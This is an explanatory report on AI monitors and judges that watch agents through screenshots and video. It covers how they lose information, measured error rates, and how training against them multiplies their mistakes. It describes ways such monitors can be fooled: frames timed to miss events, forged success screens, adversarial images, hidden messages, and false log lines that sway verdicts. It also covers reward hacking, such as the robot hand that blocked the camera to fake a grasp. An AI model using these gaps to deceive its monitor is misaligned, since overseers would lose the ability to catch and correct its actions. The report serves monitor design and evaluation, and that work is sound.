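# How AI monitors that watch screens and video can be deceived by the agents they oversee

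## What a visual monitor sees and what it decides

A visual monitor is a model that looks at pictures of an AI agent's work and decides whether to raise an alarm. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as clicking, writing code or moving a robot. Developers use a second model for this because a person cannot watch thousands of runs at once, and each run can be long. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, OpenAI puts the time for one task in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer work, at about 40 minutes.

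Many monitors read only text: the commands an agent issued, the results that came back, and the reasoning it wrote down. Monitors use images when the work is visual or when the text doesn't settle what happened. Images bring their own weaknesses, and discussions of deceived monitors tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that vision models make mistakes, which anyone can check by showing them pictures. The second is that people can mislead vision models on purpose, which requires an experiment with an adversary. The third is that a monitored agent would mislead its own monitor, which is a claim about how agents behave and can't be established by showing that vision models misread pictures.

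### The parties and the pictures

The monitor watches the agent's work, and people rely on the monitor's verdict, such as a user who has given the agent access to a mailbox or a company whose payments the agent handles. They usually see only whether the monitor raised an alarm, not the images it based that decision on.

Outsiders also affect what the monitor sees, since websites and emails fill much of the screen. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report on a browser agent called Operator, sorts the risks by who might be "misaligned": the user may ask for something harmful, the model may make a harmful mistake, or the website may be hostile. Whoever builds a monitor has to choose which of these to look for, because they leave different traces. A hostile website's instructions appear on the screen, but a dishonest agent need not put anything there.

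The simplest setting is a computer-using agent such as Operator, which reads the screen from screenshots and controls a cursor and keyboard. A monitor can use the screenshots the agent already takes.

To monitor a robot visually, someone has to mount a camera, and the camera's position determines whether the gripper hides the cup. Video also contains so many frames that processing them all in detail is expensive. Google's interface for its Gemini models has a setting that caps how many tokens (the units in which a model takes in its input) an image or video may use. Developers use it to trade quality against cost and delay, according to Google's developer documentation page *Media resolution*.

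In the remaining setting, rendered output, the agent writes code and the monitor looks at what the code draws, such as a web page, chart or slide. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra builds websites and then checks that their functions work. That check matters because an image of a page can show a "Pay" button without showing whether it does anything.

These settings differ in how much of the image the agent creates. A robot changes the scene only by acting in it. A computer-using agent works on a screen that also shows software and websites other people wrote. An agent that renders a page creates nearly everything the monitor sees.

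A visual judge is a model that works the same way as a visual monitor and looks at the same sort of pictures, but it decides whether the agent did the task, often to grade or train the agent.

### From a screenshot to a verdict

Suppose an agent is paying a supplier's invoice on a 1920 × 1080 display, and a monitor should object if the money is going to the wrong account. The monitor is a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text. What is on the screen goes through several steps before the monitor answers, and most of those steps discard information.

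The first is capture. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a loop in which the model asks for an action and the developer's application performs it and sends back the result. Taking a screenshot is one of 17 actions the model can ask for. Claude often asks for several at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and only the screenshot returns a picture. So the agent largely controls when pictures are taken, unless the application takes its own. If an application asks a person to confirm important actions, Anthropic advises doing so before each one runs, because a batch can complete a multistep action within one turn. The same advice applies to a monitor, because if it waits for the picture, a payment may already have gone through.

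A screenshot records only what is on the display at that instant. It misses the part of the page below the visible area, the windows behind the front one, files, network traffic, and anything that appeared and disappeared between two screenshots.

Next, the image shrinks to fit the model's size limits. On the standard tier of Claude models, no side may exceed 1,568 pixels, and the whole image may use no more than 1,568 visual tokens. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives 1456 × 819 as the resized dimensions of a 1920 × 1080 screenshot. That keeps about 58% of the pixels, and a digit 12 pixels tall becomes about 9 pixels tall. The size table in Anthropic's *Vision* lists the same 1456 × 819 for a 3840 × 2160 display, which leaves a 12-pixel digit under 5 pixels tall. OpenAI's models have a similar step. In OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000 × 6000 image takes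 35,344 patches at original detail and 2,500 at the "high" setting, about a fourteenth as many.

Anthropic leaves it to the developer's application to shrink screenshots from the computer-use tool, and rejects images that are too large. It also offers a zoom action, which captures one region at full resolution. Zooming can make an account number in small print legible, but only if something prompts the model to look there.

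A monitor can also lose information for reasons other than image size. Claude receives no metadata from an image file, so a Claude-based monitor can't use a time stamp stored there unless the application passes it along as text. Claude also uses only the first frame of an animation, and Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read.

The model then divides the picture into patches. For Claude a patch is a block of 28 × 28 pixels and counts as one visual token, so the cost of an image is

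tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The resized screenshot takes 52 × 30 = 1,560 tokens, with some blank padding along the bottom edge to fill out the last row. Each patch holds 784 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 2,352 numbers. Dividing the picture loses nothing in itself. But an account number now lies across several patches, and the model has to put it back together.

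Claude 4.7 and later models process a 1920 × 1080 screenshot without shrinking it, using 2,691 tokens. A developer who runs an older model as the monitor to save money may therefore be giving it a blurrier picture than the agent had.

The image encoder comes next. Developers of commercial models publish little about theirs, but the usual design goes like this. The encoder turns the numbers *p* in patch *i* into a vector,

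*x*ᵢ = *W p*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ,

where *W* is a matrix learned in training and *e*ᵢ marks the patch's place in the picture. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer every patch's vector takes in a weighted mixture of the others, so that a patch with half a digit in it comes to carry information about the other half. A last mapping puts the vectors into the form in which the language model receives its words.

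The encoder's losses are harder to list than those from resizing. Training pushes it to preserve differences that helped in training, which may not include the difference between two long account numbers. OpenAI asked Operator to find the genome of an Ebola strain online and report the first 60 letters. Operator reached the right page in all ten attempts but misread or miscounted the letters every time. It made similar errors with random-looking strings such as access keys and Bitcoin addresses, and account numbers are strings of this kind. These results date from January 2025 and do not show whether the encoder or the language model lost the letters.

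Finally, the language model receives the visual tokens and a text prompt. The prompt contains the question and perhaps part of the trajectory, which is the full record of what the agent saw and did during a run, including any reasoning it wrote. The wording of the question matters a good deal, because a model asked to look for suspicious instructions on the page may correctly answer "none" even though the wrong account number is visible.

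One common way to turn the model's answer into a decision is to have the model produce a score *s* for how likely it is that something is wrong, and to raise an alarm when *s* reaches a threshold *t*. A miss is a case where something is wrong but the monitor raises no alarm, and a false alarm is one raised when nothing is wrong. Lowering *t* gives fewer misses but more false alarms. Two standard measures are recall, the share of bad cases that set off an alarm, and precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

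When a visual judge passes a run that failed, this report calls the error a false acceptance. It is the judge's version of a miss. Papers on judges call it a false positive, which is confusing because a monitor's false positive is a false alarm. A miss leaves one bad action undetected, but a false acceptance during training also rewards the agent for the failed run.

### An early deployed monitor

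OpenAI released its Operator agent in January 2025 with a visual monitor and published the monitor's accuracy. The monitor supervised the agent as it worked and paused the run when it detected a possible prompt injection on the screen. A prompt injection is third-party text, in a web page or an email for instance, meant to make the agent follow instructions that its user never gave. The user then decided whether to continue.

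OpenAI tuned the monitor for high recall and tested it on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, in which testers play the attacker. It caught all but one, for a recall of 99%, and its precision was 90%. The attempt it missed was a borderline example that had not worked on Operator. The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use.

These results are good, but the sample of attacks is small. With one miss in 77, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate extends to about 7%. OpenAI's testers had also already thought of these attacks. After new discoveries in one session, the company raised recall from 79% to 99% in a day. This shows that it could update the monitor quickly, but the 79% is probably a better guide to how the monitor would perform against a previously unseen attack.

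The 90% precision figure also needs care, because precision depends on how many harmless screens are in the test. With 76 detected attacks and 46 false alarms, precision is 76 / 122, or 62%. OpenAI must have calculated the 90% on a different mix of screens, with about eight false alarms for every 76 detected attacks.

For this report, the monitor's main limit is that it was designed to detect hostile text from third parties, not deceit or honest mistakes by the agent. When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 ordinary tasks, it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, such as sending an email to the wrong recipient. Such errors can occur with no hostile text on the screen, which leaves an injection monitor nothing to detect. To address them, OpenAI had Operator ask for confirmation before important steps. It also added a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites whenever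 the user stopped looking, which in effect made the user the visual monitor.

Four months later OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a stronger model, o3, and left the monitor unchanged. The company called the monitor the primary layer of defence against injection and described its input as the "current screenshot". A single screenshot is a sensible input for detecting hostile text, which is either on the screen or not. But an agent's misconduct often shows only across a sequence of screens, as when the account number on one screen differs from the number on the invoice three screens earlier. Operator's successor had "multiple automated monitors and filters" against injection, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which gives no accuracy figures for them.

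### Monitors in the 2026 documents

Anthropic also scans screenshots for injected instructions. In 2025, a suspicious screenshot led Claude to ask the user for confirmation before its next action, according to Anthropic's documentation at the time. According to the current guide, the classifiers instead steer the model to check whether the instruction really came from the user. The alarm therefore goes first to the agent. This is reasonable when the website is the adversary and the agent is on the user's side, but it would not protect against a dishonest agent.

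Other monitors do examine the agent's own conduct. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, a product that lets Claude work on a user's files and applications, has an automatic mode in which Claude reviews each action before it runs and blocks what it finds unsafe. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands and can refuse them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the broadest system, a "misalignment monitor" that receives the model's inputs, written reasoning, actions, and tool results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that this monitor covers all outside use in which the model works with tools.

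A screenshot is a tool output, so such a monitor could see it. OpenAI's list of inputs does not specify whether a screenshot arrives as an image or as a text description. The difference matters because a monitor that receives text depends on whoever wrote the description.

The screenshot scanners look for hostile text, while the conduct monitors work from largely textual records. A monitor that examined images to catch its own agent deceiving someone would combine the two tasks, and Operator's 99% figure does not estimate how well it would perform.

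### How many alarms are real

Even a monitor as accurate as Operator's produces mostly false alarms when bad screens are rare. Let *b* be the share of screens that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless screens that set off an alarm. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

*r b* / (*r b* + *f* (1 − *b*)).

Operator's monitor had a recall of *r* = 0.99 and a false-positive rate of *f* = 46 / 13,704, or 0.34%. Suppose one screen in 10,000 is bad. In a million screens, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 bad ones and also flag about 3,356 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 3% of its roughly 3,455 alarms would be real. A reviewer would dismiss about 34 false alarms for each real one, and may well start dismissing alarms out of habit.

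| Share of screens that are bad | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% |

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, but a plausible one. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, or about six per 10,000 tasks. These flags are not confirmed cases, and their rate is per task, while the rate in the example is per screen.

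The false alarm rate is the main reason that only 3% of alarms are real. Better recall would hardly raise that share, because the monitor already catches nearly everything. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 34 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

Long runs also make it more likely that a false alarm will interrupt the user. If false alarms were independent across screens, a harmless run of 100 screens would have a 29% chance of at least one interruption. The true figure is probably lower, because screens in the same run resemble each other and false alarms would cluster. Still, these interruptions put pressure on developers to raise the threshold and accept more misses.

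### How a verdict goes wrong

The arithmetic treats every miss alike. For someone trying to fix a monitor, the cause matters more than the count.

Sometimes the captured images don't show the event that matters. In the invoice example, the agent might correct the account number on one screen and change it back before the next capture, or the confirmation page might show only the supplier's name. Even a monitor that read every image perfectly would approve the payment, so a better vision model wouldn't help. Checking where the money went requires other evidence, such as the bank's log.

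In other cases the image shows the event but the model misreads it, for example by reading a 3 as an 8 or mistaking a greyed-out button for an active one. These errors are accidental, and a sharper image or a stronger model helps. Accuracy tests of visual judges measure this kind of error.

Other pictures are deliberately shaped to make the model misread them. These range from a crude fake success message to an adversarial image, which someone has altered slightly so that a model will misread it. A monitor may have little defence against even a plain forgery, and Anthropic tells developers not to rely on Claude to detect fake or synthetic images. A website, a user or the agent itself could be responsible. An investigator cannot tell which from the verdict alone, or even whether anyone shaped the picture, because a monitor can misread a 3 as an 8 with or without tampering. To call it deception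 by the agent, the investigator would have to know how the picture came about and what the agent was trying to achieve.

Steganography, the practice of hiding a message so that observers do not notice it, is a separate case because the monitor may make no error about anything it was asked. An agent could produce an accurate chart that also contains a hidden message for another agent. The monitor could read the chart correctly and be right to approve it as a chart. The visible content contains nothing objectionable, so reading it more accurately would not help.

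## How visual monitors fail when nothing is trying to deceive them

Omitted events and misread pictures cause errors even without an adversary. Most measurements of these errors come from visual judges, because researchers can give an agent a task with a known outcome and count how often the judge is right, whereas real misconduct is rarer and harder to label. The results partly apply to monitors. A false rejection, where the judge fails a run that succeeded, corresponds to a monitor's false alarm. But a judge is told what to look for, while a monitor has to detect things nobody listed in advance, so a judge's accuracy probably overstates the accuracy of a monitor built on the same model.

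### Events between frames

Suppose a camera films a robot for one minute, and at some point the gripper spends two seconds pushing a glass towards the edge of the table. The monitor receives a frame every three seconds, starting at a random moment within the first three. It sees the push only if one of those frames falls inside the two-second window, and the chance of that is 2/3. In general, for an event lasting *d* seconds and frames Δ seconds apart,

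P(caught) = min(1, *d* / Δ).

The monitor gets 20 frames this way. If the developer instead draws 20 frames independently at random times in the minute, each has a 2/60 chance of landing on the push, so

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − 2/60)²⁰ ≈ 0.49.

On average, both methods put two thirds of a frame on the push. Random sampling wastes some of those frames because two or more land on the push 14% of the time, and at other times it leaves long gaps. Evenly spaced frames, three seconds apart, can't capture a two-second event twice. For a fixed number of frames, even spacing is therefore better when events come at unpredictable times.

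| Time between frames | Chance of catching a two-second event |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 100% |
| 3 seconds | 67% |
| 5 seconds | 40% |
| 10 seconds | 20% |
| 50 seconds | 4% |

The last row assumes a 40-minute run sampled at 48 evenly spaced frames. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) uses 48 screenshots as the default for a judge of phone agents.

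The formula also assumes that the event's timing is independent of the sampling times. This is often false for a computer-using agent, because its screenshots usually follow its actions. If a warning pops up right after a click and fades before the next capture, the monitor will miss it however often the agent repeats the step.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, put the usual gap between an agent's screenshots at three to five seconds, the time the model needs to think, act and wait for the screen to settle. During that gap, they write, the agent misses notices that appear and then disappear, video and animation, and all sound. To measure the effect, they wrote 100 browser tasks that depend on such content. They also built a layer that samples the screen about three times a second between steps, transcribes speech, and has the agent's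 model write a short note on what is new. With this layer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 82 tasks instead of 38, and GPT-5.4 solved 57 instead of 37. Gemini 3 Flash solved only nine more, which could be chance.

These results are for agents, and not all of the gain came from seeing more. For Claude, 19 of the 44 extra tasks came from a better-organised prompt that listed the elements on the page. But a monitor that relies on the agent's screenshots has the same gaps, and unlike the agent, it can't wait and look again.

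Extra frames don't always help either. Li and Shi tried five ways of choosing them, and all five scored between 56% and 58% with Claude. The images alone raised Claude's score by one point, but raised it by ten when the model also described them in words. They lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 12 points, apparently because they made the model worse at placing its actions.

Their default method keeps a new frame only if at least 1% of the pixels have changed. That works for slides and pop-ups, but a 20-character account number in small type covers less than 0.1% of a 1920 × 1080 display. A monitor that has to detect a changed payment detail would need a much more sensitive test.

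### Covered windows and small print

*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how covered windows mislead a judge. The benchmark has 181 office tasks on Windows, 78% of which involve more than one application. Most tasks have several checkpoints, such as whether the agent has resized a photo. The judge, a vision-language model called Qwen3-VL-Plus, reads the trajectory and decides which checkpoints the agent reached. On a sample of 100 tasks with 518 checkpoints, it agreed closely with two human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.87 for the checkpoints and 0.83 for the final outcomes.

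Hidden windows caused the judge to make errors in both directions. It wrongly passed a step when another window covered the real state, because it relied on an action history that suggested success. It wrongly failed a step when the agent briefly reached the right state and then minimised the window or switched to another, because it treated missing evidence as failure. In both cases the screenshot didn't show whether the step had succeeded. The right answer was "cannot tell", but the judge could only answer yes or no.

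Similarly, in the invoice example, if the agent clicks "Pay" and immediately switches to the mail program, the monitor has a record of the click but no screenshot of the result. A monitor that can report missing evidence could then request another screenshot.

Resizing also loses detail, and a developer with a fixed budget can send many small pictures or a few large ones. Wang and colleagues compared three combinations of picture number and size, at roughly equal cost, on 931 phone runs that human annotators had labelled as successes or failures. The table shows the judge's accuracy with two underlying models.

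| Screenshots per run | Resolution | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/4 | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 | 1/16 | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

The difference between 16 and 48 screenshots is smaller than the sampling error, which is about one point for each figure with 931 runs. The drop at 192 screenshots is real. With that many, the judge sees nearly every step but can read little of what is on the screen.

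The best mix of frame count and frame size depends on what the monitor has to find. These judges had to recognise a finished task, and the evidence for that often stays on the screen for several steps. A monitor needs many frames to catch a two-second slip and large frames to catch a wrong digit. It could scan small frames first and then reopen the important ones at full size, if the application kept the originals.

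### State that no screenshot shows

Some facts never appear on the screen, and others can only be inferred from what does. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), a paper on judging desktop tasks by checking the state of the computer, describes a run in which an agent had to put the VLC media player into full-screen mode. The final screenshot showed the playback controls, which VLC can display over a full-screen video as well as in a window. The judge took them as proof that the video was in a window and failed the run. The benchmark determined whether the video was full-screen by comparing the size of the window with the size of the screen, a check the judge never made.

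That error was a false rejection, but hidden state can also produce a miss. A settings page may show a switch in the "on" position before the program has saved the change. If the save then fails, a monitor can wrongly conclude from an accurate screenshot that the setting was changed. Wang and colleagues found that judges based on GPT-5-mini got seven phone runs wrong because a change did not show up in the screenshots.

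### Pictures that show the answer

Judges also make mistakes when the evidence is in plain view. Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods with five underlying models each, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88% of the time before discussing their differences. The best result, 90.9%, came from a simple method that gives Gemini 3 Flash the task, the list of actions and 48 screenshots. The same method reached 90.8% with GPT-5-mini, compared with 88.2% for a method that works mainly from text, using a phone's own description of the elements on its screen. On phone tasks, then, pictures add only a little to a good text record.

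An overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly false rejections or false acceptances. The researchers identified the runs that at least four of five published methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were false rejections. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78, and 71 were false acceptances.

The two models also erred for different reasons. GPT-5-mini most often erred by relying on the last screenshot and overlooking proof of success from the middle of the run. Qwen tended to ignore conditions in the task, such as a request for the *nearest* car park, or to accept half-finished work. Both models passed some runs because the final screen looked roughly right. *Interactive Reward Agent* gives a desktop example of this, in which a user asked for warnings about dangerous websites and the judge passed a run that had chosen the wrong protection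 level in Chrome's safety settings.

Using Qwen to check GPT-5-mini would have helped little. Of the 18 failed runs that GPT-5-mini wrongly passed under most methods, Qwen also wrongly passed 17, so requiring both models to approve would have caught only one more. Using GPT-5-mini to check Qwen would have worked much better, catching most of the 71 failed runs that Qwen wrongly passed. A second model is useful only if it tends to be right where the first is wrong, and a developer has to measure that on labelled runs.

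### The Universal Verifier

Microsoft's Universal Verifier is a visual judge for web tasks whose design targets several of these faults. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a process with these main steps:

1. A model writes a rubric, a list of separate criteria for success, from the task alone. Earlier versions wrote and scored the rubric in one go, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
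2. The model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each. A picture from the middle of a long run can therefore count as much as the last one.
3. It extracts the evidence from those pictures and drops criteria that turned out not to apply, such as what to do if a product is sold out.
4. It scores the rubric from the agent's actions and then again with the screenshots. A discrepancy may mean that the agent claimed something it never saw. Where the two conflict, the screenshots take precedence.
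5. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.
6. The verifier gives a score for how well the agent worked, a yes-or-no verdict on the outcome, and a list of where things went wrong.

A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes about 65 model calls, many in parallel, but the verifier catches small errors. For example, one agent reported that an image-captioning system had improved a standard score by 6.2%, when the page the agent had opened listed 2.8%. The search for side effects is the part closest to a monitor's job, because no rubric can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong.

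The researchers tested the verifier on 246 runs by a small web agent called Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs, and at least two outside annotators labelled each of the other 106. The paper reports as its main result that the verifier's false acceptance rate was near zero, compared with at least 45% for an earlier judge, WebVoyager, and at least 22% for another, WebJudge.

That comparison changes both the judge's design and the model it runs on. WebVoyager's judge ran on GPT-4o and WebJudge on o4-mini, both much older than GPT-5.2, which the Universal Verifier uses. So Rosset and colleagues also ran the two earlier judges on GPT-5.2.

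| Judge and model | False acceptances, in-house set | False rejections, in-house set | False acceptances, outside set | False rejections, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

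On the in-house set, the newer model alone closes about 80% of WebVoyager's gap in false acceptances and about 70% of WebJudge's. On the outside set, it closes about 60% of WebVoyager's gap and 45% of WebJudge's. So the headline figures overstate how much the design helps, because a good deal of the improvement comes from the newer model.

The researchers still attribute the verifier's advantage to its design, with some justification. GPT-5.2 made the older judges stricter overall, so they also rejected many more successful runs. With the same model on the in-house set, the Universal Verifier passes fewer failed runs and rejects fewer successful ones than either older judge. On the outside set, it passes far fewer failed runs but rejects more successful ones than WebVoyager does. The design helps, but it accounts for only part of the fall from 45% to 1%.

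The 8% is also a better guide than the 1%, which comes from the in-house set the developers used to refine the verifier. The verifier's published rates imply that this set contains only about 59 failed runs, too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of several per cent.

Even if a verifier approves only 8% of failed runs, many of its approvals can be wrong when most runs fail. The rates on the outside set imply about 88 failures and 18 successes. The verifier approved about 7 of the failures and 13 of the successes, so more than a third of the runs it approved had failed. For the same reason, a monitor with a low error rate can still raise many false alarms when real problems are rare.

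The human labels have limits too. Outside annotators first judged each run on their own. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 34 verdicts on the outcome, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator recalled an agent that had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911. It set all the right filters but chose a car that was not the cheapest on the screen. The annotator had trusted the careful process and missed the wrong answer. Cases like this suggest that the verifier catches details people overlook. But annotators who have just read an argument for failure are no longer judging independently, so the rise in agreement after they read it, from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63, is weaker evidence than their original verdicts.

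### Whether the verdict follows the outcome

A judge can also be right for the wrong reasons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, propose a test for this. A reliable judge should change its verdict when the outcome changes, and keep it when only the presentation does. They write the second half as

*Ŷ* ⊥ Φ | *S*,

which means that once we know what happened (*S*), the verdict (*Ŷ*) should not depend on how the evidence is presented (Φ), for instance on the order of the frames, the style of the images or the wording of the question.

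Their benchmark, GridWM-Judge, uses simple grid worlds in which an agent picks up keys, opens doors and walks to a goal. The researchers take a successful run from the simulator, change one thing in the world, such as the position of the goal, and replay the same actions so that the run fails. The judge sees each run separately, next to an example of success that shows the task. It scores a point only if it labels the first run a success and the altered run a failure. Guessing each verdict at random would get both right 25% of the time.

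| Judge (432 pairs) | Passes the good run | Fails the bad run | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 93% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3-32B passed everything, so a test that measured only whether verdicts stay the same when the presentation changes would give it a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues call this a stability trap. Claude failed nearly everything. Averaging the first two columns gives Claude 52% and Qwen 50%, so their ordinary accuracy would be about the same. Neither would be useful as a monitor, because Claude would send reviewers too many false alarms and Qwen would never raise an alarm at all.

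However, a model's leniency can change with the prompt. In a separate comparison, Claude got both runs right in 22% of pairs when the researchers asked for a verdict directly, and in 54% when they asked for a structured one. Also asking for a structured rationale lowered that to 37%. The rationale made little overall difference for GPT-5.4, but changed it from a lenient judge to a strict one. A developer who changes a monitor's prompt should measure both kinds of error again.

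The other half of the test keeps the run the same and changes how it is presented to the judge. The researchers showed ten models the same key frames either as one composite picture or as separate images. For successful runs, the verdict differed between the two formats in 36% of 1,620 comparisons. Average accuracy hardly changed, because 277 corrections offset 274 new errors. The prompts and test dates also differed, so the layout may not be the only cause. Reversing the order of the frames changed whether the verdict was correct in 21% of 1,080 comparisons. No individual effect in that analysis stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests, so the figures show that verdicts are unsteady but not that a particular model or format is responsible.

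The models often could not get the facts from the images, though they could reason about most of these runs once they had the facts. On 98 pairs, the researchers replaced the pictures with a list of observable facts about the run, leaving out the goal and the result. GPT-5.4 went from 47% of pairs right to 77%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 60% to 93%. With both the facts and the pictures, Gemini reached 99%.

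The judges also did poorly on more realistic scenes. In 100 pairs from simulated 3D homes, again with a successful example for reference, GPT-5.4 judged both runs correctly 16% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 20%, both worse than random guessing. These percentages should not be taken as estimates for a current monitor, because all of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra and a grid world is very different from a payment screen.

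The method is easier to transfer than the scores. A developer could record an agent paying an invoice in a test environment, repeat the run with one change that sends the money to the wrong account, and check that the monitor flags only the second run. The developer could also replay the first run in a different screen theme to test whether the monitor ignores harmless visual changes.

### Text that outweighs the picture

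Honest text alongside the pictures, such as a status message or the agent's own reasoning, can help a monitor, but it causes problems when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues tested a version of the phone judge with only three screenshots and found that adding the agent's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve Qwen's.

In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, Zhao and Yang (2026) measured how much one false sentence can change a judge's verdict. They took short clips of robots at work from a collection in which people had marked whether the robot was making progress or losing it. The judge classified each clip from up to 12 frames, first without added text and then with a line from a supposed execution log saying that the robot was advancing the task. As a control, they used a neutral line of similar length about how the camera had recorded the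 frames.

They also had to rule out lucky guesses. In their sample, 97 of the 120 clips that showed progress came from the start of a recording, compared with only 3 of the 120 that showed lost progress. A judge could use a clip's position in the recording to guess the answer without following the motion. So they counted only clips on which the judge answered "losing progress" for the normal frames and "making progress" for the same frames in reverse. The table shows how often the added line overturned a correct verdict.

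| Judge | Overturned by the false progress line | Overturned by the neutral line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16 of 95 | 7 of 95 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 17 of 74 | 3 of 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 of 91 | 0 of 91 |

The false line did 10 to 35 percentage points more damage than the neutral one. Part of the change is noise, since repeating the question with no added text changed five or six verdicts per judge. Gemini's effect nearly vanishes on the 56 clips that all three judges had read correctly. The effect on GPT-6.1 Sol is too large to dismiss, even though that model read the clips about as well as Gemini when given only the frames. A false line about losing progress moved it further, by 56 points on clips that showed progress. All three judges worked with low image detail and little or no reasoning, which may have made them rely more on the text.

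This can happen without deception. A robot's controller may log a successful grasp because the gripper closed, even though the object has already slipped out. The false acceptances in *WindowsWorld* look similar, since the action history suggests success and the picture lacks the information to disprove it. In the robot clips, the picture did contradict the text, but the judge sometimes accepted the text anyway.

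Zhao and Yang also tested false claims that the task was complete, choosing for each clip a claim that had already changed the judge's answer. When they asked again with the same claim, Qwen gave the wrong verdict on 37 of 73 clips, compared with 7 for irrelevant log lines chosen in the same way. The claims had no detectable effect on Gemini. They came from the researchers, who were looking for weaknesses, and not from a robot. The result matters for ordinary use because it shows that susceptibility varies a great deal between models, so a developer can't infer one model's susceptibility from another's result.

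A one-sentence warning that the log might be inaccurate, with an instruction to judge from the frames, removed most of the effect. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the false progress line overturned 1 of 91 verdicts instead of 32. But the warning also led judges to make less use of accurate logs. An accurate log had raised Gemini's accuracy on clips of lost progress by 12 points over a neutral line, and the warning eliminated that gain.

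The researchers recommend withholding the log for questions about what is visible. A monitor that also has to judge what happened off the screen needs the log, because text may be its only evidence of those events. It could record what the pictures show before it reads the log, then treat any disagreement between the two as a reason to investigate.

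## How training against a visual judge rewards misleading behaviour

In 2017 researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, but it learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a training method in which a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the one closer to the goal. From many such choices, a reward model learns to score the agent's behaviour. The agent practises to raise its score, and the person then compares new clips.

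The trick could arise without anyone designing it, because an agent trained this way starts by acting at random, and some of its early movements presumably put the hand between the camera and the ball. In a flat image with few depth cues, those clips looked like successful grasps, so training made such movements more common. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

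An agent that learns to mislead a visual judge is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developers meant the score to measure. Accuracy tests measure the judge's error rate on a fixed collection of runs, but training changes how the agent behaves. The agent produces more of whatever the judge scores highly, including failures the judge wrongly passes, so a false acceptance rate measured before training can be much too low afterwards.

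### How training multiplies a judge's errors

A common way to train an agent is to reward high scores and charge a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, the rule by which the agent chose its actions before training. The aim is to maximise

E[*r*] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where *r* is the judge's score, π₀ is the starting policy and π is the new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies are, and β sets the price of drifting. The best possible policy gives each trajectory τ the probability

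π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(*r*(τ) / β).

The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(score/β). At the optimum, *r* − β log(π/π₀) must be the same for every trajectory, because otherwise moving a little probability from one trajectory to another would improve the total. Solving for π gives this formula.

In an invented example with β = 0.2, a robot has to open a certain drawer. In some failed runs it opens a different drawer, which is a wrong-object failure. The judge can't tell the drawers apart, so it gives a score of 0.6 for opening either one. The other failures, in which the robot mostly achieves nothing, score 0.2.

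| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/0.2) | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.6 | 20.1 | 3.41 | 42% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14% | 0.6 | 20.1 | 2.81 | 35% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.88 | 23% |

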